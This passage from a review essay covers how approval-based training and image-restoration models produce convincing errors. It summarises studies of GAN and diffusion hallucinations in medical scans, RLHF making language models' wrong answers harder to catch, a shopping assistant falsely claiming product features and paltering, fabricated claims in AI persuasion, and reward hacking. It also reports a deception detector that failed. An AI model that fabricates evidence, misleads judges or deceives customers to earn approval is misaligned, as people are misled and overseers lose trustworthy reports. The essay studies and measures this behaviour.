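The pictures with invented anatomy also had high SSIM scores, because SSIM averages its comparison over the whole image and a false vessel occupies very little of it. Another team lost about 0.3 points because it made the empty background around the head almost perfectly black, where the complete scans contained noise. Muckley and colleagues call that loss clinically irrelevant. Training on SSIM would therefore have strongly rewarded this team for reproducing the noise, but given a team almost no reward for removing a false vessel.

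The radiologists also judged each picture next to the complete scan, which showed them the right answer. Experts whose approval is used as a reward usually don't have such a reference. The scan makes a false vessel far easier to catch, so it lowers f in the approval formula. The radiologists' agreement with SSIM is therefore weak evidence of how radiologists would judge the same pictures without the scan.

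### False structures in CT scans

Kc, Zeng, Soni and Badano of the US Food and Drug Administration also found that restored images can resemble the originals overall but be wrong in places. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026), they reduced CT images to a quarter of their resolution and had two GANs restore them. The restored images looked convincing, but one showed a single loop of bowel as two and contained a plaque-like spot that wasn't in the original. In another, fat had become as dark as air. Radiologists look for even small amounts of air where it doesn't belong, so this error could affect a diagnosis.

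Their detection method cuts the restored image and the original into matching small squares. It splits each square into coarse, medium and fine detail and measures how well the two versions agree at each level. It flags a square if the versions stop agreeing at a level too coarse for the loss of detail to be acceptable. The researchers set the cut-off using false structures they had marked by hand after consulting a medical officer. The table gives the results for 188 images with sharper detail than the GANs' usual training images. PSNR is a standard measure of pixel accuracy, and higher is better.

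| Method | PSNR | SSIM | Squares flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple interpolation | 32.9 | 0.818 | 39.0% |
| First GAN (SRGAN) | 33.7 | 0.860 | 6.5% |
| Second GAN (SR-WGAN) | 36.1 | 0.878 | 7.5% |

The second GAN is better than the first on both overall measures but has more flagged squares. Kc and colleagues say that false alarms could account for the increase, so the table doesn't prove that the second GAN adds more false detail. It does show that overall similarity can clearly improve without local errors decreasing. The images also all come from a single patient.

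The percentages don't measure invention alone. The method flagged 39% of the squares for simple interpolation (the first row), which only smooths between the available pixels and so can hardly invent a loop of bowel. The researchers also count the removal of a real structure as a hallucination, which makes sense medically, so the figures include lost detail as well as added detail.

A smaller experiment on four MRI scans compares the benefit of a network with that of more measurement. The method flagged 1% of squares with all the lines, and 11% with half the lines and no network. With a third of the lines, it flagged 31% without a network and 22% with one. The network helped and its pictures looked good, but they were further from the truth than a plain reconstruction from half the lines.

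### Why the most accurate picture can look blurred

These failures have a mathematical side that better training can't remove. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, define two quantities for any program that restores images. Distortion is the average difference between the restored image and the original, by whatever measure of difference one chooses. Perceptual quality depends on how far the distribution of restored images is from that of real images, and it ignores which original each restored image belongs to. If an ideal judge sees one image, equally likely to be real or restored, then

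chance of a correct verdict = ½ + ½ × (total variation distance between the two distributions).

This judge, like a GAN's ideal discriminator, can only guess once the two distributions match. A program could match them by ignoring the patient and returning a random scan from the archive.

Let P(D) be the smallest distance from real images that any program can reach while keeping its average distortion at or below D. Blau and Michaeli prove that P(D) never rises as D grows, since a looser limit on distortion can't make the best achievable realism worse. For most standard distances, they prove that the curve is also convex, so a program that is already very accurate has to give up a lot of realism for any further gain in accuracy. They also show that when the measurements leave real doubt about the original, no measure of distortion guarantees that minimising it will produce realistic images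 across different restoration problems.

Suppose a fast scan leaves a 30% chance that a patient has a small lesion at a certain spot. A lesion there has brightness 1, and healthy tissue has brightness 0. The table compares three things a program could show to every patient with this scan.

| What the program shows at the spot | Average squared error | Lesions missed, per 100 patients | False lesions, per 100 patients |
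|---|---|---|---|
| A grey smudge of brightness 0.3 | 0.21 | Depends on the reader | Depends on the reader |
| Healthy tissue every time | 0.30 | 30 | 0 |
| A lesion at random, 30% of the time | 0.42 | 21 | 21 |

The smudge has the smallest squared error because it is the probability-weighted average of everything that could be there. A judge of realism would reject it, because no real scan has a smudge of that kind. If the program always draws healthy tissue, each image looks real, and the missing lesions can be detected only by looking at the collection as a whole. Choosing at random makes both the individual images and the collection realistic, but it gives the wrong answer for 42 patients in 100.

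In this sense the blurred picture is more truthful. It shows nothing that the measurements don't support, and a radiologist who sees a smudge can order a slower scan. But a specialist who judges pictures one at a time for realism will reject the blurred one and approve the other two, neither of which shows that the measurements leave room for doubt. Training on such approvals would push a program towards producing pictures like those two. Blurring can, however, make a faint lesion too faint to notice.

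Blau and Michaeli prove that a program that picks at random from the possible originals, according to their probability given the measurements, is perfectly realistic and has exactly twice the minimum squared error (0.42 against 0.21 in the third row). Perfect realism therefore never requires more than doubling the minimum squared error, and sometimes a much smaller increase is enough.

### How much uncertainty realism adds

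Blau and Michaeli's definition of realism doesn't depend on the patient's measurements. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter one. It compares the distribution of the program's possible outputs for a given set of measurements with the distribution of originals that could have produced them. Quality is perfect if the two distributions match for every set of measurements.

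They measure uncertainty by the entropy power of the error, which describes how widely the error spreads once the measurements are known. For a single quantity with a bell-shaped distribution, it equals the variance. The inherent uncertainty is the spread of the possible originals, which no program can reduce without more data. Their main result is that any program with perfect quality has at least twice the inherent uncertainty.

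A program with perfect quality draws its picture at random from the possible originals, and the patient's true image is, in effect, another independent draw from the same possibilities. The error is the difference between the two draws. The entropy power of this error is at least the sum of the entropy powers of the two draws, by a standard inequality of information theory. Each draw's entropy power equals the inherent uncertainty, so the error's entropy power is at least twice that uncertainty.

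Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues work this out for a single number X, such as the brightness of one pixel, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The scanner measures Y, which is X plus noise of variance σ². The inherent uncertainty is then N = σ²/(1 + σ²). If P is the largest permitted divergence between the program's outputs and the possible originals, they give the minimum uncertainty as

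U(P) = N × [1 + (P + 1 − √((P + 1)² − 1))²].

With noise of variance 1, N is 0.5. The best guess is half the measured value, and the true value scatters around it with a variance of 0.5. A program that always outputs the best guess has an uncertainty of 0.5 but meets no demand for realism. To be perfectly realistic, it has to add random noise that reproduces this scatter, which raises the uncertainty to 1.0. At a permitted divergence of 0.25, the formula gives an uncertainty of 0.625.

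That middle value looks too low. Under the usual definition of symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the paper uses, a program that adds noise of variance v has a divergence of ½ × (v/0.5 + 0.5/v) − 1. When v is 0.25, the divergence is 0.25 and the total uncertainty is 0.75, so the outer square in the published formula appears to be a slip. Either way, the two end points are correct, and the last step towards perfect realism adds a lot of uncertainty, since going from a divergence of 0.25 to zero accounts for at least half of the total increase.

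The doubling depends on the strict definition of realism, though. In the same example, a program could multiply the measured value by 0.71 instead of 0.5. Its outputs would follow the same bell curve as the real values, so no judge who saw only the outputs could tell them apart. The average squared error would be 0.59, not much more than the minimum of 0.5. Because the program adds no randomness, the uncertainty as Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues define it would stay at 0.5. Making outputs look real to a judge who doesn't have the measurements can therefore add much less error than their theorem suggests, because the theorem applies to programs that reproduce the full range of possibilities for each patient.

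Their experiments suggest that the conflict also arises in practice. Among more than a dozen programs that enlarge photographs fourfold, none combined low uncertainty with high scores for realism. The researchers used an upper bound for the uncertainty because nobody can yet estimate the entropy of whole images accurately. A wide spread of errors is different from a false vessel, though both become more likely when a program has to choose between several possible originals.

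### Showing the doubt alongside the picture

Most of this conflict comes from the requirement to show a single picture. A program that samples at random from the possible originals can produce ten pictures instead. In the lesion example, about three of the ten would show a lesion, and the chance that none did would be under 3%. Every picture would look like a real scan, and the radiologist would still see that the measurements don't establish whether there is a lesion.

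A map that highlights the uncertain parts of a single realistic picture serves the same purpose and takes less time to read. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues review several ways to make one. In conformal prediction, developers run the program on cases where they know the truth, measure its errors, and use those errors to set a range around each new prediction. The ranges contain the truth in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. This guarantee is an average over patients like those in the known cases, so it can fail for a patient with a rare disease. A map that rates each pixel separately can also show that a vessel's brightness is uncertain without making clear that the vessel may not exist.

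Specialists who approve pictures one at a time can't reward a program for expressing uncertainty, because the uncertainty appears only when they compare several pictures or see the map. The pictures also show only the possibilities that the program has learned. If a translator is trained only on healthy T1 images, as in one of Cohen, Luck and Honari's experiments, all ten of its pictures may show a healthy brain. The radiologist would then take their agreement as a sign of certainty.

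## Persuasive wrong answers from language models

Unlike a scan, a language model's answer can come with reasons and quotations, and a reader short of time has to judge the answer largely by them. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch even when nobody asks the model to deceive. Researchers often cite the study as evidence that rewarding approval teaches models to mislead, but a later inspection of the code found that it supports a narrower conclusion.

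### Judges before and after RLHF

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model, to imitate existing answers and arguments. They then applied RLHF in two separate runs, each with a different reward model. The task-specific reward model predicted people's verdicts on arguments about this kind of question. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' replies to their own prompts. For the programming task, they used Deepseek-Coder-7B and rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. Passing those tests had a correlation of 0.59 with a programmer's verdict, close to the 0.63 correlation between two programmers' verdicts.

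Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the reading task, and 10 computer science and electronic engineering students judged the programs. They rated, in steps of 25%, their confidence that an output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. Correct verdicts earned them more money. For each task, they judged outputs on 250 questions, produced by the models before and after RLHF. They did not know which version had produced an output, and no judge saw the same question twice.

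| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| False approval rate, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |
| Judges' overall error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Share of judges who made more errors after RLHF | 71% | 76% | 90% |

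Correctness barely rose in any of the three runs. The false approval rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so each comparison is between two wrong outputs on the same question.

After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, the judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing between two possible answers. If about half of the model's answers were correct, s − f equals 1 minus twice the error rate, so it fell from about 0.14 to about −0.17. A negative value means that an approved answer was less likely to be correct than a rejected one, so further training on those verdicts would have favoured errors. With the general reward, s − f stayed slightly positive, at 0.04.

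The judges remained careful. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled the judges far less often.

### What the wrong outputs looked like

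Both versions of the reading model invented evidence. Before RLHF, the inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. Afterwards, they resembled the made-up economic statistics in the example about open-access journals. The later version also quoted real passages out of context, which is harder to catch because a reader who looks up the quotation will find it. Its errors of cause and effect were less obvious, and its arguments were more consistent. One earlier answer began by defending option A and ended by defending option B, which a judge could reject without knowing the story.

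Wrong programs from the later model could pass all of the three to five tests that a judge wrote, while those from the earlier model typically failed the first. In one pair of wrong programs, the later model's passed every test the judge tried, even though it passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%. The later model's programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled loops and conditions. Judges who couldn't follow the logic relied on testing instead, and the programs did well on those tests. The programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

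A language model can produce persuasive wrong answers without anything like an intention to mislead. A program that handles the simple cases but fails the difficult ones is rewarded in training and looks correct to a programmer in a hurry.

This may also explain why a method for detecting deception failed. Other researchers had built a classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and it almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model deliberately trained to sabotage programs on a secret cue. Wen and colleagues tried an improved version on their own model, and it did little better than guessing. They conclude that methods which catch planted deception may miss deception that arises by accident. Another possibility is that the model couldn't recognize that its program failed the difficult cases, so its activations contained no information about the error for the classifier to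 detect.

### Training without the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on this work and then critiqued it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The critique appeared in the 2026 blog track of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that had published the original paper a year earlier. According to the code, the model in the reading task saw only the first 482 tokens of each story during RLHF, less than a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it judged that 86% to 89% of the cut versions lacked enough information to answer the question. Both reward models saw the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story.

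Under these conditions, the model could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have identified it. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Before RLHF, the model already answered B 88.5% of the time.

They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model and the full stories. The original Llama-2 model can't process texts that long, so they switched to Llama-3.1-8B. They also rewrote the prompts and had the model reason before answering, whereas the original had answered first and argued afterwards. The table compares three runs.

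| | Story given to the model | Story given to the reward model | Newer model and prompts | Accuracy after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | First 482 tokens | None | No | About 50% |
| Corrected setup | Full | Full | Yes | 72% |
| Corrected setup with the story removed again | First part only | None | Yes | Little better than guessing |

In the corrected setup, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward rose with it, the opposite of the original finding. The third run is harder to interpret. Chandna and colleagues call it reward hacking when the reward rises and accuracy falls, as it did slightly when they re-ran the original code. The third run didn't show this pattern, even though the stories were missing again. So the missing stories weren't enough to produce it, and the newer model or the new prompts must have helped to remove it. They did not test these changes separately.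 The new prompts describe a check that marks each quotation as verified or unverified against the story, and tell the reward model to distrust the unverified ones. That alone could greatly reduce the reward for invented quotations.

Their definition is also stricter than the claim they were testing. Wen and colleagues reported that approval rose while correctness stayed about the same, which would also describe a model that earned more reward while its accuracy stayed near chance. The third run therefore doesn't rule out that RLHF has this effect when the story is missing.

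Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings, and no human judged the results. The corrected model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody knows how often readers would have approved the wrong answers. They also found that the software for the programming task had cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But they did not re-run that task, and they say they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts accounted for most of the effect there.

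Wen and colleagues reply that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They argue that real judges with little time can't check a long article either, and that earlier experiments on debate between models also kept the text from the judge. They add that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs short. Chandna and colleagues point out that judges in the debate experiments had other help, including a tool that verified quotations, and that the original paper never mentioned the cuts.

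The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the model being trained. Many raters approve summaries of texts they haven't read, but a developer who wants correct answers about a story has no reason to hide most of it from the model being trained. Even the reward model had less information than the judges it was supposed to imitate, because the people in the final evaluation had the passage.

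Despite the critique, readers and programmers did approve more of the later models' errors, however the models came to make them, and the programming result still holds. But the reading experiment can't be taken to show what a standard RLHF pipeline does. With the story missing, training could hardly raise correctness, so the model could earn more approval only by making its arguments more convincing. With the story available, a correct answer was apparently the easier way to earn the reward. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how much ordinary training leads models to act on it. The same conditions can arise without a mistake in the code, whenever someone trains a model on questions that it can't answer and its judges can't check.

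### A sales assistant that says yes

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a model acting as a shopping assistant. The model could look up product data, while the customer saw only prices and asked for a particular feature, such as 5G support. The researchers set the data for the cheapest of three products so that the feature was present, absent or not listed, so the model didn't always have the answer. They ran 1,200 scenarios for each case and compared Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction.

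| Feature in the product data | Model claimed the product had it, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not listed | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Since the three cases were equally common, the data supported a "yes" from the assistant 73% of the time before RLHF and 39% afterwards. Satisfaction went up, with more than 80% of the answers receiving the highest rating.

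Missing information made the false claims more common, which fits Chandna and colleagues' explanation of the reading experiment. But the last row shows that the model also made false claims when it had the information. When the data showed that the product lacked the feature, the model claimed the opposite about two-thirds of the time after RLHF. The customers couldn't see the data, so a false "yes" pleased them as much as a true one, and a truthful "no" disappointed them.

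Liang and colleagues also checked whether the model had become confused about the facts. They put the same point to it as a multiple-choice question and took the probability it gave to each option as an estimate of its belief. These estimates changed much less than its claims to customers. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to the truth, and the researchers measure it as

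index = 1 − |correlation between the model's estimated beliefs and its claims|.

The index is 0 if the claims follow the beliefs exactly and 1 if the two are unrelated. A perfectly consistent liar also scores 0, because he has to keep track of the truth to state the opposite. RLHF raised the index by 0.285.

One of the behaviors that increased most was paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, such as advertising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. A reviewer who checked each sentence for accuracy would find no errors. The researchers estimated how much worse customers' purchases turned out when an answer contained paltering, and this loss nearly doubled after RLHF, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale.

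The setting made deception easy and profitable, and the models were small. On two broader sets of questions, RLHF increased paltering and three other misleading styles by only 4% to 10%, compared with 27% to 58% in the shop. People also barely agreed on which answers showed these styles (0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the claims about product features are stronger evidence. The models came from an earlier project in which the same group proposed hindsight feedback, which means having raters judge an answer after seeing its consequences.

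### Persuasion on request

Nobody told the models in these RLHF experiments to mislead anyone, whereas most research on AI persuasion measures how far a model can shift people's opinions when instructed to. A strong ability to persuade means that training could produce a high false approval rate, but it doesn't show that approval training will do so. To detect a trained tendency, researchers have to compare a model before and after training, or vary the information it has about what its judge wants.

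In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models could persuade people. In the experiments, 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models, which were instructed to win them over to a given position. The researchers measured how far people's agreement moved on a 100-point scale. They also had another AI model check 466,769 factual claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate.

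The most persuasive instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence. It made conversations 27% more persuasive than asking the model to be as persuasive as it could. But with this instruction, 62% of the claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another.

One of their methods closely resembles an approval reward. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The table shows the effects of this and three other changes.

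| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses each reply (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training on the most persuasive earlier conversations (open models) | No clear change | +4.9 points |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Instruction to use fabricated information (Llama-3.1-405B) | No clear change | −2.5 points |

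The first row shows that selecting for changed minds reduced accuracy slightly. The third row shows a far larger loss, but it compares two versions of a commercial model, and only OpenAI knows what else changed between them. The second row is an exception, because imitating successful conversations made the models more accurate but no more persuasive.

According to the last row, falsehood itself doesn't persuade people. When the researchers told a model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but no more convincing. Across all the conditions, persuasion rose with the number of claims, and the number of false ones made no further difference. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as some evidence that the errors are a by-product of producing so many claims. In the combinations they judged most persuasive, the models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate,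 compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% inaccurate. That is between six and seven false claims per conversation instead of about one.

A falsehood produced as a by-product can do as much damage as a deliberate one if the audience doesn't notice it. Some of the same researchers examined this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared recent models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the models still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

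The advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

People had almost no sense of which claims were true. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with the feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with a feeling of having learned a lot, and about as strongly with changed opinions. If we treat each claim as an output and its effect on the listener as approval, s and f are nearly equal. Replacing a false claim with a true one then adds almost nothing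 to the reward, so rewarding persuasion does not discourage a method that produces more claims and checks them less. It doesn't favour false claims over true ones either, and the models' accuracy varied widely, with some more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less accurate.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed many of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about lasting political influence but less so about approval rewards, because raters usually give their verdict right after reading the answer, when the effect is strongest.

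### Trust in inaccurate medical answers

People can also trust a wrong answer that nobody designed to be persuasive. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and had a language model answer them. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, and that the usual treatment is a tube to drain the air from around the lung. The model said that surgery might help but was not guaranteed to.

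Four physicians judged whether each of the model's answers was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low. They then showed members of the public 30 answers from each group and 30 from doctors, in three experiments with 100 participants each.

Participants could not tell the sources apart. They correctly identified the source of 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the accurate AI answers and 50% of the inaccurate ones, and felt about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Without knowing the source, they rated the inaccurate AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. They also reported a strong tendency to follow the advice in the inaccurate answers, some of it potentially harmful, and to seek unnecessary medical care.

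Length can't explain this result, because the inaccurate AI answers averaged 40 words and the doctors' 47, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants did find the AI answers easier to understand. They rated their understanding at about 4.5 out of 5 for both accurate and inaccurate AI answers, and 4.3 for the doctors' answers, several of which contain typing errors and abrupt notes. It is reasonable to want clear answers from a doctor, but the clarity of the AI answers didn't indicate whether they were accurate.

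An answer could be classed as "low accuracy" when three physicians answered "maybe" and one answered "yes", so some of these answers may have been doubtful rather than wrong. The four physicians rated the accuracy of only the AI answers, so the doctors' answers used for comparison were not confirmed to be correct. Shekar and colleagues also did not compare the model before and after any training, so their results describe how people judged the answers and can't show why the model wrote as it did. The participants were members of the public, but the source of an answer also influenced medical experts, who rated the AI answers significantly higher when they did not know where the answers came from.

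## Tests that separate approval from correctness

More verdicts of the same kind can't show whether approval rose because the outputs improved or because their errors became harder to detect. Five tests can help, because each adds something the original verdicts lacked: the right answers, errors in known places, a better-equipped judge, a rule that every correct output must satisfy, or a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the user wants.

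### Scoring a sample before and after training

The most direct test needs outputs from before and after training, the judges' verdicts on them, and the right answers. The developer uses these to calculate s, f and correctness for each version. If correctness rose and f did not change, the training worked. If correctness did not change but f rose, the extra approval went to undetected errors, which is the pattern Wen and colleagues reported. If only s rose, the system's correct outputs became easier to recognise.

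Detecting a large change in f doesn't take many answers. If f doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, about 40 wrong outputs from each version give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A rise from 0.3 to 0.4 takes about 350. If the system is right 60% of the time, finding that many wrong outputs means establishing the correct answers for about 100 outputs per version in the first case and nearly 900 in the second.

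The test covers only tasks whose answers someone can establish. Training may improve a system on those tasks and teach it to bluff on the rest, and the test would measure only the improvement. The answer key can also contain mistakes. If the people who wrote it accepted the same errors as the judges, the test counts those errors as correct.

### Planting known errors

A developer who can't establish the right answers can insert errors on purpose and count how many the experts catch. Suppose that experts catch 60 of 100 planted errors and also flag 30 natural ones, all of which turn out to be genuine. If they catch natural errors at the same rate as planted ones, then

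natural errors ≈ 30 / 0.6 = 50,

so they missed about 20. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate a fish population from the share of tagged fish that turn up in a later catch.

Given chance alone, catching 60 of 100 planted errors is compatible with a true detection rate of about 50% to 69%, which puts the number of missed natural errors between roughly 13 and 30. The assumption that planted errors are as hard to spot as natural ones is a much bigger problem. Training against the judge undermines it by removing the errors that experts catch and leaving the ones they miss. If the experts caught only 20% of the natural errors, their 30 flags would imply 150 errors, of which they missed 120 instead of 20. After approval training, the estimate is therefore better read as a minimum.

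Experts who know that someone has planted errors may also check more carefully than they do at work. The test would then overstate how many errors they normally catch.

### False anatomy planted in brain scans

In medical images, a useful planted error has to look like real anatomy. *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that creates such errors in restored brain MRI scans. The paper distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the scanner's measured data, from extrinsic ones, which fit the data but differ from the true image.

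A consistency check can catch only intrinsic errors, which contradict the scanner's measurement. It calculates what the scanner would have measured if the restored picture were true and compares that with the actual measurement. But different pictures can fit the same incomplete measurement. Suppose the scanner records only the sum of two neighbouring pixels, and the sum is 10. If the true values are 5 and 5, a restoration of 3 and 9 fails the check because it adds up to 12, but 3 and 7 passes even though both pixels are wrong.

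HalluGen builds on a diffusion model that restores blurry scans. At each denoising step, the model also shifts the picture towards agreement with the data. To plant an intrinsic hallucination, HalluGen picks a patch 16 to 24 pixels wide and reverses that shift inside it. To plant an extrinsic one, it keeps the picture in agreement with the data but pushes the patch away from the true image, both in its pixel values and in the features a separate vision network detects. The denoising keeps the patch looking like brain tissue. HalluGen stops pushing shortly before the end so that the edges blend in, and starts again if the patch has not changed enough.

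Kim and colleagues applied this to 1,450 brain slices, degraded to imitate a cheap low-field scanner. They made three versions of each: an ordinary restoration, one with planted intrinsic hallucinations and one with planted extrinsic ones. A program sorted the tissue inside the altered patches into grey matter, white matter and fluid. Its overlap with the true tissue, where 1 is a perfect match, fell from 0.86 in the ordinary restorations to 0.36 in the altered ones. FID, which compares sets of images, stayed low. Two experts shown a mix of altered images and ordinary restorations identified them correctly 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

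The table gives the average squared error inside the selected patches.

| | Disagreement with the measured data | Difference from the true image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary restoration | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| Intrinsic hallucination | 0.039 | 0.058 |
| Extrinsic hallucination | 0.003 | 0.041 |

The extrinsic hallucinations are almost twice as far from the truth as the ordinary restorations, but they fit the data even better, so a developer who chose between restorations by their fit to the data alone would pick the hallucinations.

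Alterations can also go undetected when the true image is available. Kim and colleagues tested how well various scores separate altered images from ordinary restorations. They measured the probability that a score ranks a random altered image as worse than a random ordinary one, where guessing gives 0.5. The similarity measure SSIM reached 0.52 for intrinsic hallucinations and 0.40 for extrinsic ones, so it tended to rate images with extrinsic hallucinations as better than ordinary restorations. A new measure that gives most weight to the worst-matching patches reached 0.81 and 0.75.

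Two experts who marked natural hallucinations by hand in 50 images barely agreed on where the hallucinations were. Their agreement was κ = 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect. Kim and colleagues take 0.60 as the minimum for reliable labels. Planting errors avoids this problem because their locations are known in advance.

Planted errors can also train an automatic detector. Kim and colleagues trained a network to recognise the altered versions from the restored picture and the measured data, without the true image. By the same ranking probability, it scored 0.91 on intrinsic hallucinations and 0.77 on extrinsic ones. It scored 0.73 on pictures with natural errors from three other restoration programs. So the planted errors share some features with natural ones, though the 0.73 depends on labels that people assigned by hand.

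The experts' 50.5% comes from only two people. It also makes planted errors less useful here, because experts who can't tell altered images from ordinary ones will flag both equally often, and their flags can't then be used to estimate how many natural errors exist. The images show only healthy adult brains, and HalluGen can't place a chosen structure such as a tumour, so the collection lacks the errors most likely to harm a patient.

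### Giving the judge more time, tools or information

Another test is to give the same outputs to two groups of judges, one with more time, better tools or more information. If the better-equipped group approves fewer outputs, the other group may have approved some that contained errors it didn't detect. Suppose the less-equipped group approves 78% of outputs and the better-equipped group approves 66%, while both approve known-correct outputs at the same rate. Then the less-equipped group approved at least 12 wrong outputs in every 100 it judged. The true number may be higher, because the better-equipped judges can still miss errors.

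The known-correct outputs matter because closer inspection also finds faults in good material. In *Assessing the capacity of a denoising diffusion probabilistic model* (Deshpande, Özbey and colleagues, 2023), a diffusion model learned to generate images of breast tissue slices from computer-simulated examples. The results looked excellent, but when people without medical training checked 200 of them for obvious errors, they found major breaks in the ligaments in about one in three. They also found such breaks in one in six of the training images, so up to half of the apparent failures may have reproduced a fault in the data.

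If approval doesn't fall, the outputs may still be wrong, because the extra help may be irrelevant to the error. More time with the same video would not have revealed that the robot's hand was empty, and the raw scanner data can't reveal an extrinsic hallucination. But the right help can make a big difference, as it did when Wang and colleagues' radiologists had a real X-ray for comparison.

### Judges who defend a choice they did not make

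These tests treat a judge's verdict as a measurement, and *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that asking the judge for reasons may do little to check a doubtful one. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of AI answers and chose the better one in each pair, as in RLHF. For four of each person's choices, the next page showed the rejected answer, said that the participant had selected it, and asked why it was better. Participants raised no objection in 91% of the 200 swaps.

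One participant chose the answer that Lucifer is called the morning star because of an association with Venus. The page then showed the other answer, that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experiments found it when people chose between photographs of faces.

The 91% isn't an error rate for RLHF labels, since ordinary labelling doesn't swap anything. It also doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. Nine people who had never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so some had noticed and said nothing. Many of the choices were probably close, because participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. But if people will justify a verdict they never gave, a plausible justification is poor evidence that they examined the output. Judges also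 can't be relied on to notice when software reverses their verdicts. Wu recommends having judges state their criteria before they choose, which at least prevents them from inventing criteria to fit the choice.

In a separate experiment, Wu reversed some of the labels used to train reward models. Reversing 10% lowered a model's accuracy at predicting which of two answers people preferred by only 0.9 points. The margin by which it separated good answers from bad ones was more sensitive, halving when about 16% of the labels were reversed for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Reversing half the labels left no information in them, and choosing the reward model's favourite among 64 answers then worked no better than choosing at random. The favourite's score still rose with the number of answers, as the highest of many scores always does, so a rising reward can't replace checking a sample.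 Wu's own check used another reward model, trained on the unaltered labels, so it measured agreement with those labels rather than correctness.

AI judges have a different weakness, which is that they give in to open pressure. Nine of the fifteen language models that Wu tested almost always objected when falsely told they had chosen the other answer, because their real choice was still in the conversation. But when pressed to change their choice, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

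### Checking fixed rules and practical use

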